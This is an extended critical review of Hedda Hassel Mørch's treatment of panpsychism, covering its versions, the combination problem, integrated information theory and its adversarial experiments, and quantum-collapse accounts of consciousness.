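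Strawson assumes that a cause must make its effect intelligible. Anyone who accepts Hume's view of causation, which dualists use to answer Princess Elisabeth's objection, can deny this. Strawson's argument also leaves open how the experience of particles relates to their physical properties, so a dualist who believed in laws attaching an experience to every particle could accept the argument.

### Versions of the view

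Panpsychists think particles have extremely simple experiences, while panprotopsychists think they have only precursors of experience. Some panprotopsychists say nothing about what these precursors are like, so it is hard to see how they know the precursors could produce consciousness. Others, the panqualityists, say the precursors are qualities nobody experiences, such as the redness we naively imagine on an apple in an empty room. Berkeley's objection to unperceived trees would apply to these qualities too.

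A second distinction, between pure and impure panpsychism, concerns physical relations. Pure panpsychists think that experiences determine all the physical relations between them, much as what it is like to see red and orange determines how similar the two colors are. This makes everything mental, so pure panpsychism is a form of idealism, specifically objective idealism, because a tree would consist of experiences with the structure that physics describes whether or not anyone observed it. But distance and causation don't seem to follow from experiences the way similarity does, so impure panpsychists treat some physical relations as fundamental.

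Panpsychists also disagree about how simple experiences result in a human mind. Constitutive panpsychists say that a person's experience is nothing over and above many simple ones. Emergent panpsychists say that the simple experiences cause a new one, as a fire produces smoke.

Finally, cosmopsychists start from the universe instead of particles. They hold that it is conscious as a whole and that our minds derive from parts of its experience. Mørch notes that the universe does not look unified enough to be a mind, while a particle looks much more unified. But cosmopsychists may find it easier to treat physical relations as mental, since all these relations could fall within one experience.

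### Is it a form of physicalism?

Strawson considers himself a physicalist and called his best-known paper on the subject "Realistic Monism: Why Physicalism Entails Panpsychism". He and Daniel Stoljar use "physical" broadly enough to cover intrinsic properties that physics cannot describe. Mørch rejects this usage because it departs from the usual one and would make even property dualism physicalist.

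Stoljar and others count the hidden properties as a special kind of physical property. By Mørch's definitions, such properties are protophenomenal if they are beyond the reach of physics, are not themselves experiences and can constitute experience. Calling them physical does not make experience any easier to deduce from what physicists know.

Philosophers also dispute whether the view is a disguised form of dualism or idealism. Hashemi (2024), in *How to Understand Russellian Panpsychism*, argues that it should be neither. If mental and physical properties are both fundamental, he says, the view is property dualism and loses the simplicity of monism. If only the mental ones are fundamental, it is idealism, and its defenders must explain how experiences add up to space and time. They then face the hard problem in reverse, because they cannot explain the physical world.

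Hashemi proposes that there is only one kind of property, and that each property has a mental and a physical aspect. An aspect is a way of accurately conceiving the property, not something additional to it. He compares this to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or as a rabbit. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because someone who sees the duck can work out that the drawing also shows a rabbit, whereas nobody can work out what pain feels like from a description of neurons.

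Hashemi is more explicit than Mørch about what an aspect is. But he comes close to restating the problem when he explains the gap between the two aspects by saying that the property's nature allows two descriptions, neither of which we can derive from the other. One of his reasons for rejecting the idealist reading is that it would make the view less distinctive, which has no bearing on whether it is true. Mørch's scheme has room for pure panpsychists, who can accept that they are idealists.

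### Implausibility and pure structure

Many people find it absurd that an electron could feel anything. Mørch replies that good arguments should outweigh intuitions, that the intuition may not be universal, and that every theory of consciousness has some strange consequence. Panpsychists don't usually think rocks are conscious, only that the particles in them are. These replies show that panpsychism deserves consideration, but its defenders still have to show that its benefits outweigh its strangeness.

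Ontic structural realists raise a more serious objection. They agree that physics describes only structure but think there is nothing else to describe. Similarly, pure dispositionalists think physical properties are just dispositions to behave in certain ways. Dual-aspect monists could grant that structure can exist by itself and say that experience happens to realise it anyway. Mørch sees that this would make experience look redundant and so weaken their answer to the closure argument.

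She thinks their better argument is that pure structure would be indistinguishable from mathematics. For any structure the physical world might have, there is a mathematical object with the same structure. Yet the physical world is concrete, and there seem to be far fewer universes than mathematical structures. Max Tegmark accepts the consequence that every mathematically possible universe physically exists. More often, structural realists answer that physical relations are causal and mathematical ones are not, and dispositionalists say that dispositions involve a concrete power.

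### Mørch's phenomenal powers view

Mørch's own reply, developed in *Does Dispositionalism Entail Panpsychism?*, is that we do experience causal power, contrary to Hume, but only in agency and motivation. If she is right, anyone who thinks electrons have powers must either treat those powers as mysterious or suppose that they are mental or protomental.

Her most detailed defence of the underlying claim about motivation is an undated draft, *Phenomenal Powers*. She argues that if pain has any effects because of how it feels, we can't conceive of it making someone do anything except try to avoid it. People who endure or seek pain are no exception, because they have another motive, such as preventing an infection or getting a greater pleasure.

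Mørch imagines Maya, who was born unable to feel pain and has never heard that people dislike it. After a cure, Maya feels pain for the first time when she touches an electrified wire, and she endures it out of curiosity. Mørch thinks Maya could tell from this one experience that she and everyone else would try to avoid pain if they had no motive, such as curiosity, to endure it. By contrast, we can't tell how billiard balls will affect one another without observing regularities.

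Goff (2018), in *Revelation, Consciousness+ and the Phenomenal Powers View*, finds it conceivable that pain could attract creatures because of how it feels. He agrees the idea seems absurd, but thinks this is because pursuing pain is deeply irrational. On his view, pain gives us a reason to avoid it, which is different from making us avoid it. As evidence, he points out that a creature whose colour experiences have swapped causal roles doesn't seem absurd to us, although colour experiences presumably have as much causal power as pain.

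Goff's explanation also fits Maya's case. She might see at once that she has a reason to avoid pain, but to predict that she will try to avoid it, she has to assume that she acts on her reasons. Pain asymbolia is a further difficulty for Mørch, because patients with this condition report pain that doesn't hurt and that they have no inclination to avoid. Mørch suggests that their pain lacks part of what ordinary pain feels like. That may be so, but if she counts only feelings that repel us as full pain, she risks making the link between pain and avoidance true by definition. Even if she is right about pain, extending the conclusion to electrons again depends on preferring known properties to unknown ones.

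### Howell's objection

Robert Howell argued in 2015 that experiences could realise physical structure and still have no effects *as* experiences. Suppose one feeling realises an electron's charge in our world, and a different feeling realises it in another possible world where every physical event is the same. The difference in feeling then seems to have no effect on what happens, just as a brick's colour has no effect on whether it breaks a window. Dual-aspect monists could say that the second world is impossible because charge necessarily comes with its particular feeling. But if physical properties necessarily come with their feelings, zombies are impossible too, and Howell thinks dual-aspect monists then lose their advantage over physicalists.

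In *A Panpsychist Solution to the Exclusion Problem* (2024), Hashemi discusses Torin Alter and Sam Coleman's reply that a feeling can help cause something in our world even if a different feeling could have taken its place under other laws. They add that zombies, if impossible, seem conceivable only because we don't know the intrinsic nature of matter. Hashemi objects that our world and the one with the different feeling still behave identically, so the feeling seems to make no difference. On his own account, feeling and charge are aspects of one property, so neither could exist without the other, and the property as a whole has effects. But Howell could then ask whether the property has those effects because of how it feels.

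Alter and Coleman have the better reply. Even if a different feeling could have done the same job, it doesn't follow that the actual one does nothing. The result is still unsatisfying, because it allows pain to move the arm without its painfulness making any difference. Mørch's phenomenal powers view would fix this, since it implies that pleasure could not do what pain does. It would not by itself rule out zombies, because it implies that pain necessarily leads to avoidance, but not that avoidance necessarily comes from pain.

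### The combination problem

Even if experience has a role in electrons, panpsychists still have to explain human pain. William James imagined twelve men who each think of one word of a sentence. However closely they stand and however hard they concentrate, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. He thought each feeling would likewise remain "shut in its own skin".

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) divides the combination problem into three parts: how many subjects become one, how simple qualities yield rich ones such as the taste of wine, and how the causal structure of particles gives rise to the structure of our experience. According to the paper, the problem as a whole is as intractable as the hard problem.

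For constitutive panpsychists, the combination problem reopens the epistemic gap. We can conceive of particles that each have simple experiences, however they are related, without the whole having any experience. If such a gap refutes physicalism, it should also refute constitutive panpsychism. Panprotopsychists can say that the gap would close if we knew what the precursors of consciousness were like, but Mørch finds this appeal to ignorance unconvincing.

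Emergent panpsychists accept the gap because they think simple experiences cause complex ones without constituting them. But they still face the closure argument. If the experiences of particles already realise all the physical structure in the brain, the person's pain has none left to realise, so it must either be epiphenomenal or overdetermine the arm's movement, as on dualism. Mørch concedes that this undermines the claim to solve two problems at once, which she considers perhaps the most important argument for the view.

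Baysan (2024), in *Does Panpsychism Explain Mental Causation?*, uses the problem to argue that panpsychists have no advantage over dualists in explaining mental causation. Even if the experiences of quarks have effects, that does not explain why thirst makes someone drink. Panpsychists answer that human experiences inherit their effects from the simpler experiences that constitute them. Baysan replies that dualists can make a similar claim by appealing to psychophysical laws instead of constitution.

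This comparison is too generous to dualists. A wall can hold up a roof because its bricks do, and it isn't a second cause because it is nothing over and above the bricks. A law connecting two distinct things doesn't make one a cause of the other's effects in this way. But Baysan is right that panpsychists can't count mental causation as an established benefit and the combination problem as a separate difficulty. They haven't explained how a pain moves the arm unless they can explain how simple experiences constitute the pain.

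### Bonding and fusion

Philip Goff's phenomenal bonding view is meant to help constitutive panpsychists. He suggests that relations have intrinsic natures too, and that the intrinsic nature of some physical relation is co-consciousness, the relation between experiences that occur together in one point of view. If this relation joins an experience of red to one of blue, a single experience of red and blue follows, with no gap.

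It is hard to say which physical relation this is. Goff thinks it has to be a fundamental one, such as the spatial relation. But everything in space is spatially related, so any collection of particles would have a unified mind, including half a rock with some of the air around it, or a person together with a cat. Luke Roelofs defends this consequence, but most panpsychists find it too implausible. The view also assumes that the relation can join separate minds, but we know co-consciousness only from within a single mind, which gives us little reason to think it could.

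Goff later turned to cosmopsychism, but its critics think explaining how one cosmic mind contains many smaller ones is just as hard. In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness*, he proposes a hybrid view in which subjects emerge strongly, as something new, while their phenomenal properties emerge only weakly. He would still need to explain what a new subject contributes to behaviour that the particles do not.

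Mørch and William Seager defend the fusion view. On this view, when particles come together in the right way, their experiences merge into one and stop existing separately, as small drops of water merge into a larger one. The new experience then realises the structure that the old ones used to realise, so it has effects without being a second cause of them. This is the neatest answer to the threat of epiphenomenalism, but particles in the brain don't appear to merge.

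Mørch replies that brains may show strong emergence, with new behaviour that reflects their fused nature. But the theory would then depend on future science, much as interactionism does. Mørch also replies that integrated information theory may identify a physical sign of fusion without requiring any new behaviour.

Researchers have also recently looked for an answer in quantum mechanics. *Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem* (2024) adopts a version of panprotopsychism based on quantum states and events, and *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* (2025) extends the approach to animal consciousness and persons. Quantum states of whole systems might supply the physical unity that the fusion view lacks. Defenders of the quantum approach would still have to explain why a physically unified system should have a single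 point of view.

### Do Mørch's commitments affect the survey?

Mørch has been committed to panpsychism since at least her doctoral thesis, *Panpsychism and Causation* (2014), whose subtitle includes "a solution to the combination problem". She gives dual-aspect monism extra space in the book, which is not clearly unfair, since the view is less familiar than dualism and has more versions to explain.

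She is also frank about its main weakness, the combination problem, and about being a defender of fusion herself, citing her own work. The tilt is clearer in how she handles particular objections. She ends her discussion of phenomenal bonding with its implausible consequence, but follows the main problem for fusion with two replies that she has defended elsewhere. She also ends the discussion of dispositionalism with an argument of her own. She mentions Howell's objection only in a footnote, though it challenges the view's claimed advantage over dualism even before the combination problem arises.

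## Integrated information theory and other scientific theories

Mørch's best candidate for a physical sign of fusion comes from neuroscience, though she doesn't expect neuroscientists to settle the dispute over physicalism. She says they may discover what all conscious brain states have in common, but not why those states come with experience. That limit follows from Chalmers's argument that physical explanations cover only structure and function.

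Mørch mentions two leading theories of what conscious states have in common. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when many different processes in the brain, such as memory, speech and planning, can all use it. According to integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi developed, later joined by Christof Koch, consciousness depends on how strongly a system's parts constrain one another.

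Goff (2023) uses IIT to make a point like Mørch's in *Science vs Scientism in Consciousness Research*. If scientists found that consciousness always accompanies maximal integrated information, then physicalists, dualists and panpsychists could each explain the finding in their own terms. Confirming IIT would therefore show which systems are conscious, but not whether physicalism is true.

Tononi starts from features of experience that he considers self-evident, such as its unity, and argues that only integrated information could correspond to them. He concludes that consciousness is identical to maximal integrated information. Mørch (2018), in *Is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness Compatible with Russellian Panpsychism?*, separates this philosophical argument from the testable claim that consciousness and maximal integrated information always occur together. Her own proposals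 need only the testable claim.

### How IIT works

"Information" in IIT measures how much a system's present state constrains its own previous and next states. For example, two switches might each copy the other's last position. If the first is now on and the second is off, then the first was off and the second was on a moment ago, and they will swap again next. The present state rules out three of the four possible previous states and three of the four possible next ones.

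"Integration" measures how much of this information depends on connections between the parts. Theorists imagine cutting the system in two at the place where the cut loses the least information, and calculate how much less its present state would then tell us about its past and future. If we cut the link from one switch to the other, we lose information. If each switch instead keeps its own position, the two together still fix their past and future completely, but separating them loses no information, so their integrated information, Φ, is zero.

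The cut removes connections in one direction only. If signals in a system run only forwards, from input to output, we can cut the backward direction without losing anything. Mørch gives this as a reason why today's computers have much less Φ than a brain, even if they contain as much information.

Finally, a system is conscious only if it has more Φ than every system that overlaps with it, including its own parts and any larger system it belongs to. Tononi calls this the exclusion postulate. The invented values below show what might happen when a surgeon cuts most of the connections between the two halves of a brain, assuming that no other overlapping system has more Φ than the ones listed.

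| System | Φ before the cut | Φ after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Left half | 6 | 6 |
| Right half | 5 | 5 |
| Both halves | 20 | 4 |
| Both halves and the rest of the body | 12 | 3 |

Before the cut, only the two halves together are conscious. Afterwards, each half has more Φ than any system that includes both, so there are two separate minds. Some researchers think this is what happens in split-brain patients.

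IIT also fits some puzzling facts about the brain. The cerebellum has more neurons than the rest of the brain but doesn't seem to support consciousness. Defenders of IIT explain this by its sparse internal connections. During deep sleep and some epileptic seizures, neurons stay active while people lose consciousness, and Φ appears to fall. It does not fall to zero, but the exclusion postulate could explain the loss of consciousness if the Φ of the whole drops below that of some of its parts. Nobody knows whether this happens, because Φ can't feasibly be calculated exactly for anything as large as a brain. Researchers use approximations, which can disagree even for very small systems.

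### Does IIT imply panpsychism?

Koch has argued that even a proton has a little Φ, because its quarks form an integrated system. Under IIT, a proton would then be slightly conscious unless it is part of a system with more Φ, such as a molecule or a brain.

Tononi and Koch nevertheless deny that IIT leads to panpsychism. They take panpsychism to mean that everything, including tables and rocks, is conscious as a whole, and according to IIT, a table is not. Mørch uses a weaker definition, which requires only that everything is conscious, has conscious parts, or is part of something conscious. A table meets this condition because its particles are conscious, and a neuron because it is part of a conscious brain.

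The disagreement is therefore mostly about what "panpsychism" means. But even in Mørch's sense, IIT only comes close to panpsychism. An isolated photon may have no Φ, and the theory applies to systems with separate elements, whereas physicists now tend to regard particles as disturbances in continuous fields. *What is exactly the problem with panpsychism?* (2022) argues that the main obstacle to extending IIT to subatomic particles is that nothing confirms they are conscious. Brain research could support the theory's general rule, but nobody can confirm that the rule holds for protons, because they can't report experiences.

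### Combining IIT with dual-aspect monism

IIT is useful to Mørch because of its exclusion postulate. Under this postulate, when a brain comes to have more Φ than any of its parts, the parts stop being separately conscious and a single mind replaces them, as the fusion view requires. Maximal Φ could therefore be the physical sign of fusion.

In her 2018 paper, however, Mørch argues that IIT as it stands is incompatible with dual-aspect monism. The conflict arises from the scale at which theorists calculate Φ. A brain has more Φ when treated as a system of neurons acting over milliseconds than as a system of particles acting over nanoseconds. IIT therefore ties our experience to the larger scale and implies that nothing below that scale affects what the experience is like. For example, replacing your neurons with silicon ones that worked in the same way would not change your experience.

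But silicon and carbon behave differently at smaller scales. According to dual-aspect monists, a difference in behaviour must come from a difference in intrinsic nature, which panpsychists take to be experience. The person's experience is the same in both cases, and the exclusion postulate prevents the atoms from having experiences of their own. So there is no difference in experience to explain the difference in behaviour.

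Mørch suggests two ways to change IIT:

- **Apply the exclusion postulate separately at each scale.** Atoms could then keep their own experiences while the brain has a larger one. This works only if the small experiences constitute the large one, so it doesn't help the fusion view. It also means that a patch of perfectly uniform green in someone's visual field might consist of many experiences that are not green.
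- **Let small-scale structure affect the quality of experience but not its structure.** A person with a silicon brain would see colours we can't imagine, but they would differ from one another just as ours do. This is compatible with fusion, but Mørch admits that the link between qualities and microscopic structure remains mysterious.

The second change is probably better for Mørch's purposes, but it is larger than it looks. Defenders of IIT now hold that all the qualities of experience are structure, but her proposal requires qualities that can vary while structure stays the same.

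Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, considers another difficulty. Whether someone is conscious doesn't seem to depend on distant events that have no effect on their brain. Yet whether a system has maximal Φ depends on what else exists, just as being the tallest person in a room depends on who else is there. In the table above, the left half becomes separately conscious although its own Φ never changes. In a stranger case, engineers connect brains into a grid. When they attach the trillionth brain, the grid's Φ might exceed that of each brain in it, and everyone in the grid would instantly lose their separate consciousness.

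Mørch argues that almost every theory faces a version of this problem. A global workspace with one neuron removed is usually still a global workspace. Defenders of that theory can either accept many overlapping minds in one head or say that only the largest workspace is conscious, which again makes consciousness depend on what lies outside the workspace. The only other option is to deny that consciousness consists of anything more basic. Dropping the exclusion postulate would not fully solve the problem for IIT, because Φ also depends partly on conditions outside the system.

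Mørch's preferred solution is fusion. If a law of nature makes experiences fuse whenever a system reaches maximal Φ, the resulting experience can be intrinsic even though its cause is not. This means giving up Tononi's claim that consciousness and maximal Φ are identical. Fusion also makes the grid case harder to accept, because attaching a distant brain would cause a change in everyone's experience without any signal reaching them. By contrast, someone can stop being the tallest person in a room just because a taller person enters at the far end. Mørch acknowledges this problem in a footnote.

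Cermeño Aínsa (2025), in *Evaluating Panpsychism*, argues that a panpsychist theory is more likely to succeed if it is compatible with IIT and offers at least a hint of how to solve the combination problem. Mørch's proposal is a serious attempt to do both, but it makes panpsychism more dependent on IIT, which is in doubt.

### Objections and experiments

In her book, Mørch says little about these doubts beyond calling IIT controversial and citing Scott Aaronson and Tim Bayne. Aaronson, a computer scientist, objected in 2014 that a simple, repetitive network could have enormous Φ, and so be highly conscious according to IIT, without doing anything we would associate with a mind. Tononi accepted this consequence and replied that the back of the human cortex, where he locates consciousness, also contains large grids of neurons. His reply makes the consequence a little less strange, but a grid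 in a living brain does much that an isolated grid doesn't.

Bayne criticised the supposedly self-evident truths from which Tononi derives IIT. Mørch responds in her 2019 paper that such objections don't affect the experimental evidence. This reply is fair if one only needs to claim that consciousness and maximal Φ occur together, but it makes the experiments more important.

The best-known experiment is an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance what each theory predicts and what would count against it. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan. Tononi and Koch represented IIT, Stanislas Dehaene represented global neuronal workspace theory, and a consortium committed to neither theory helped design the study. *Adversarial testing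 of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports the results.

The researchers showed 256 people clearly visible images for different lengths of time. They recorded brain activity with functional MRI, magnetoencephalography (which detects the brain's magnetic fields) and electrodes inside the skull. They varied the durations because the two camps disagreed about what the brain does while an experience lasts. Defenders of IIT predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay active and synchronised for as long as a person saw the image. Workspace theorists predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when the image appeared and another when it vanished.

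Both sides were partly wrong. Some areas at the back of the brain responded for as long as the image lasted, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchronisation that IIT's defenders expected. The prefrontal cortex carried some information about the images but generally showed no second burst. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that weak measurements can't explain the missing burst, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when images appeared and other areas responded when they vanished. The consortium declared no winner, and workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data.

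The missing synchronisation is a setback for IIT, but it doesn't refute the theory's central claim. Nobody measured Φ in the experiment. The predictions depended on further assumptions about where Φ is highest and how it would show up in recordings, and defenders can revise those. For the same reason, the successful prediction gives only modest support to the claim that maximal Φ accompanies consciousness, and almost none to the idea that protons are conscious. There are also many other theories. *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, an article on PsyPost, mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 theories based on the biology of the brain.

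*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further planned tests, on mice and non-human primates. Tononi and Koch are again among the authors. The paper contains no results.

### Is IIT pseudoscience?

When the consortium first announced results in June 2023, two of IIT's three predictions had passed the agreed tests, and none of the workspace theory's had. Later that year, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected to press coverage that treated IIT as a leading, well-tested theory, and argued that the experiments did not test its core claims. Critics repeated the charge of pseudoscience in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025.

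Tononi and colleagues replied in the same journal that the dispute is a clash between two paradigms. Many of their critics think a system is conscious if it carries out the right computations. According to IIT, consciousness depends on the system's physical causal structure, so a computer could behave just like a person without being conscious. Other researchers, including some who doubt IIT, have defended it as legitimate science. In a survey of the field, only a small minority fully endorsed the word "pseudoscience".

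The label seems too strong, because Tononi and Koch agreed in advance to predictions that could fail, and one of those predictions did. But the critics are right that the experiment did not test the theory's most distinctive claims. Mørch's use of IIT depends on two of these claims: that very simple systems can be conscious, and that a mind's parts lose their own consciousness when the whole has more Φ than they do.

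### Consciousness and quantum collapse

Chalmers and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen use IIT differently, combining it with quantum mechanics to explain how consciousness might affect the physical world.

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a state that combines several possible positions. When physicists measure its position, they always find just one. Many describe this as the superposition collapsing when it is measured, but the theory doesn't specify what counts as a measurement. The physicist Eugene Wigner suggested that a measurement is an observation by a conscious being. Other interpretations explain collapse without consciousness or deny that it ever happens.

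Mørch argues that Wigner's idea doesn't support Berkeley's idealism, as some people think, because a particle already exists in a superposition before anyone observes it. Observation therefore changes the particle but doesn't create it. She also discusses QBism, which interprets quantum probabilities as a person's expectations about their own future experiences. Its main proponents deny that it is a form of idealism, though it may sound like one.

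Mørch sees two obstacles for interactionists who hope that consciousness chooses the outcome of a quantum collapse. First, whether a neuron fires usually depends on huge numbers of particles, whose average behaviour is predictable even when each particle's is not. The brain might amplify tiny events or keep larger states in superposition, but most researchers think it is too warm and wet for superpositions to last. Second, quantum mechanics fixes the probability of each outcome, so if minds favoured some outcomes, those outcomes should occur more often than physicists predict.

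Chalmers and McQueen avoid the second obstacle by proposing that consciousness causes collapse without choosing the outcome. On their view, consciousness resists superposition. When a person observes a particle in a superposition, the person's conscious state briefly enters one too, then collapses, and the particle collapses with it. In an earlier version, consciousness could never be in a superposition. But quantum mechanics implies that constant measurement stops a system from changing (the quantum Zeno effect), so a mind that never entered a superposition would be stuck in a single experience.

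To make the proposal precise, they use Φ as a measure of consciousness. In principle, experimenters could then put systems with different values of Φ into superpositions, perhaps using quantum computers, and see how quickly the superpositions collapse. This isn't yet possible. Even a positive result would not refute physicalism, because a physicalist could say that the physical basis of consciousness is what resists superposition. But Mørch thinks it would weaken the evidence for physical causal closure by showing how a non-physical mind could have effects without violating quantum mechanics.

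Mørch doubts that these effects would amount to agency. Chalmers and McQueen can say that consciousness collapses brain states involved in decisions as well as in perception. But if a brain were in a superposition of moving and not moving an arm, pain could only cause one or the other at random. It could not have the effect that interactionists wanted to explain, which is making the person more likely to move the arm *because* it hurts.

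Mørch also doubts that we can make sense of what a superposed experience would be like. She asks how someone could experience a visual field as entirely blue and entirely orange at once, or whether there would briefly be two subjects, each seeing one colour. Wigner proposed that consciousness causes collapse partly because superposed experience seemed to make no sense. Chalmers and McQueen have to allow such experience, if only briefly, so they lose part of the original reason for the view.
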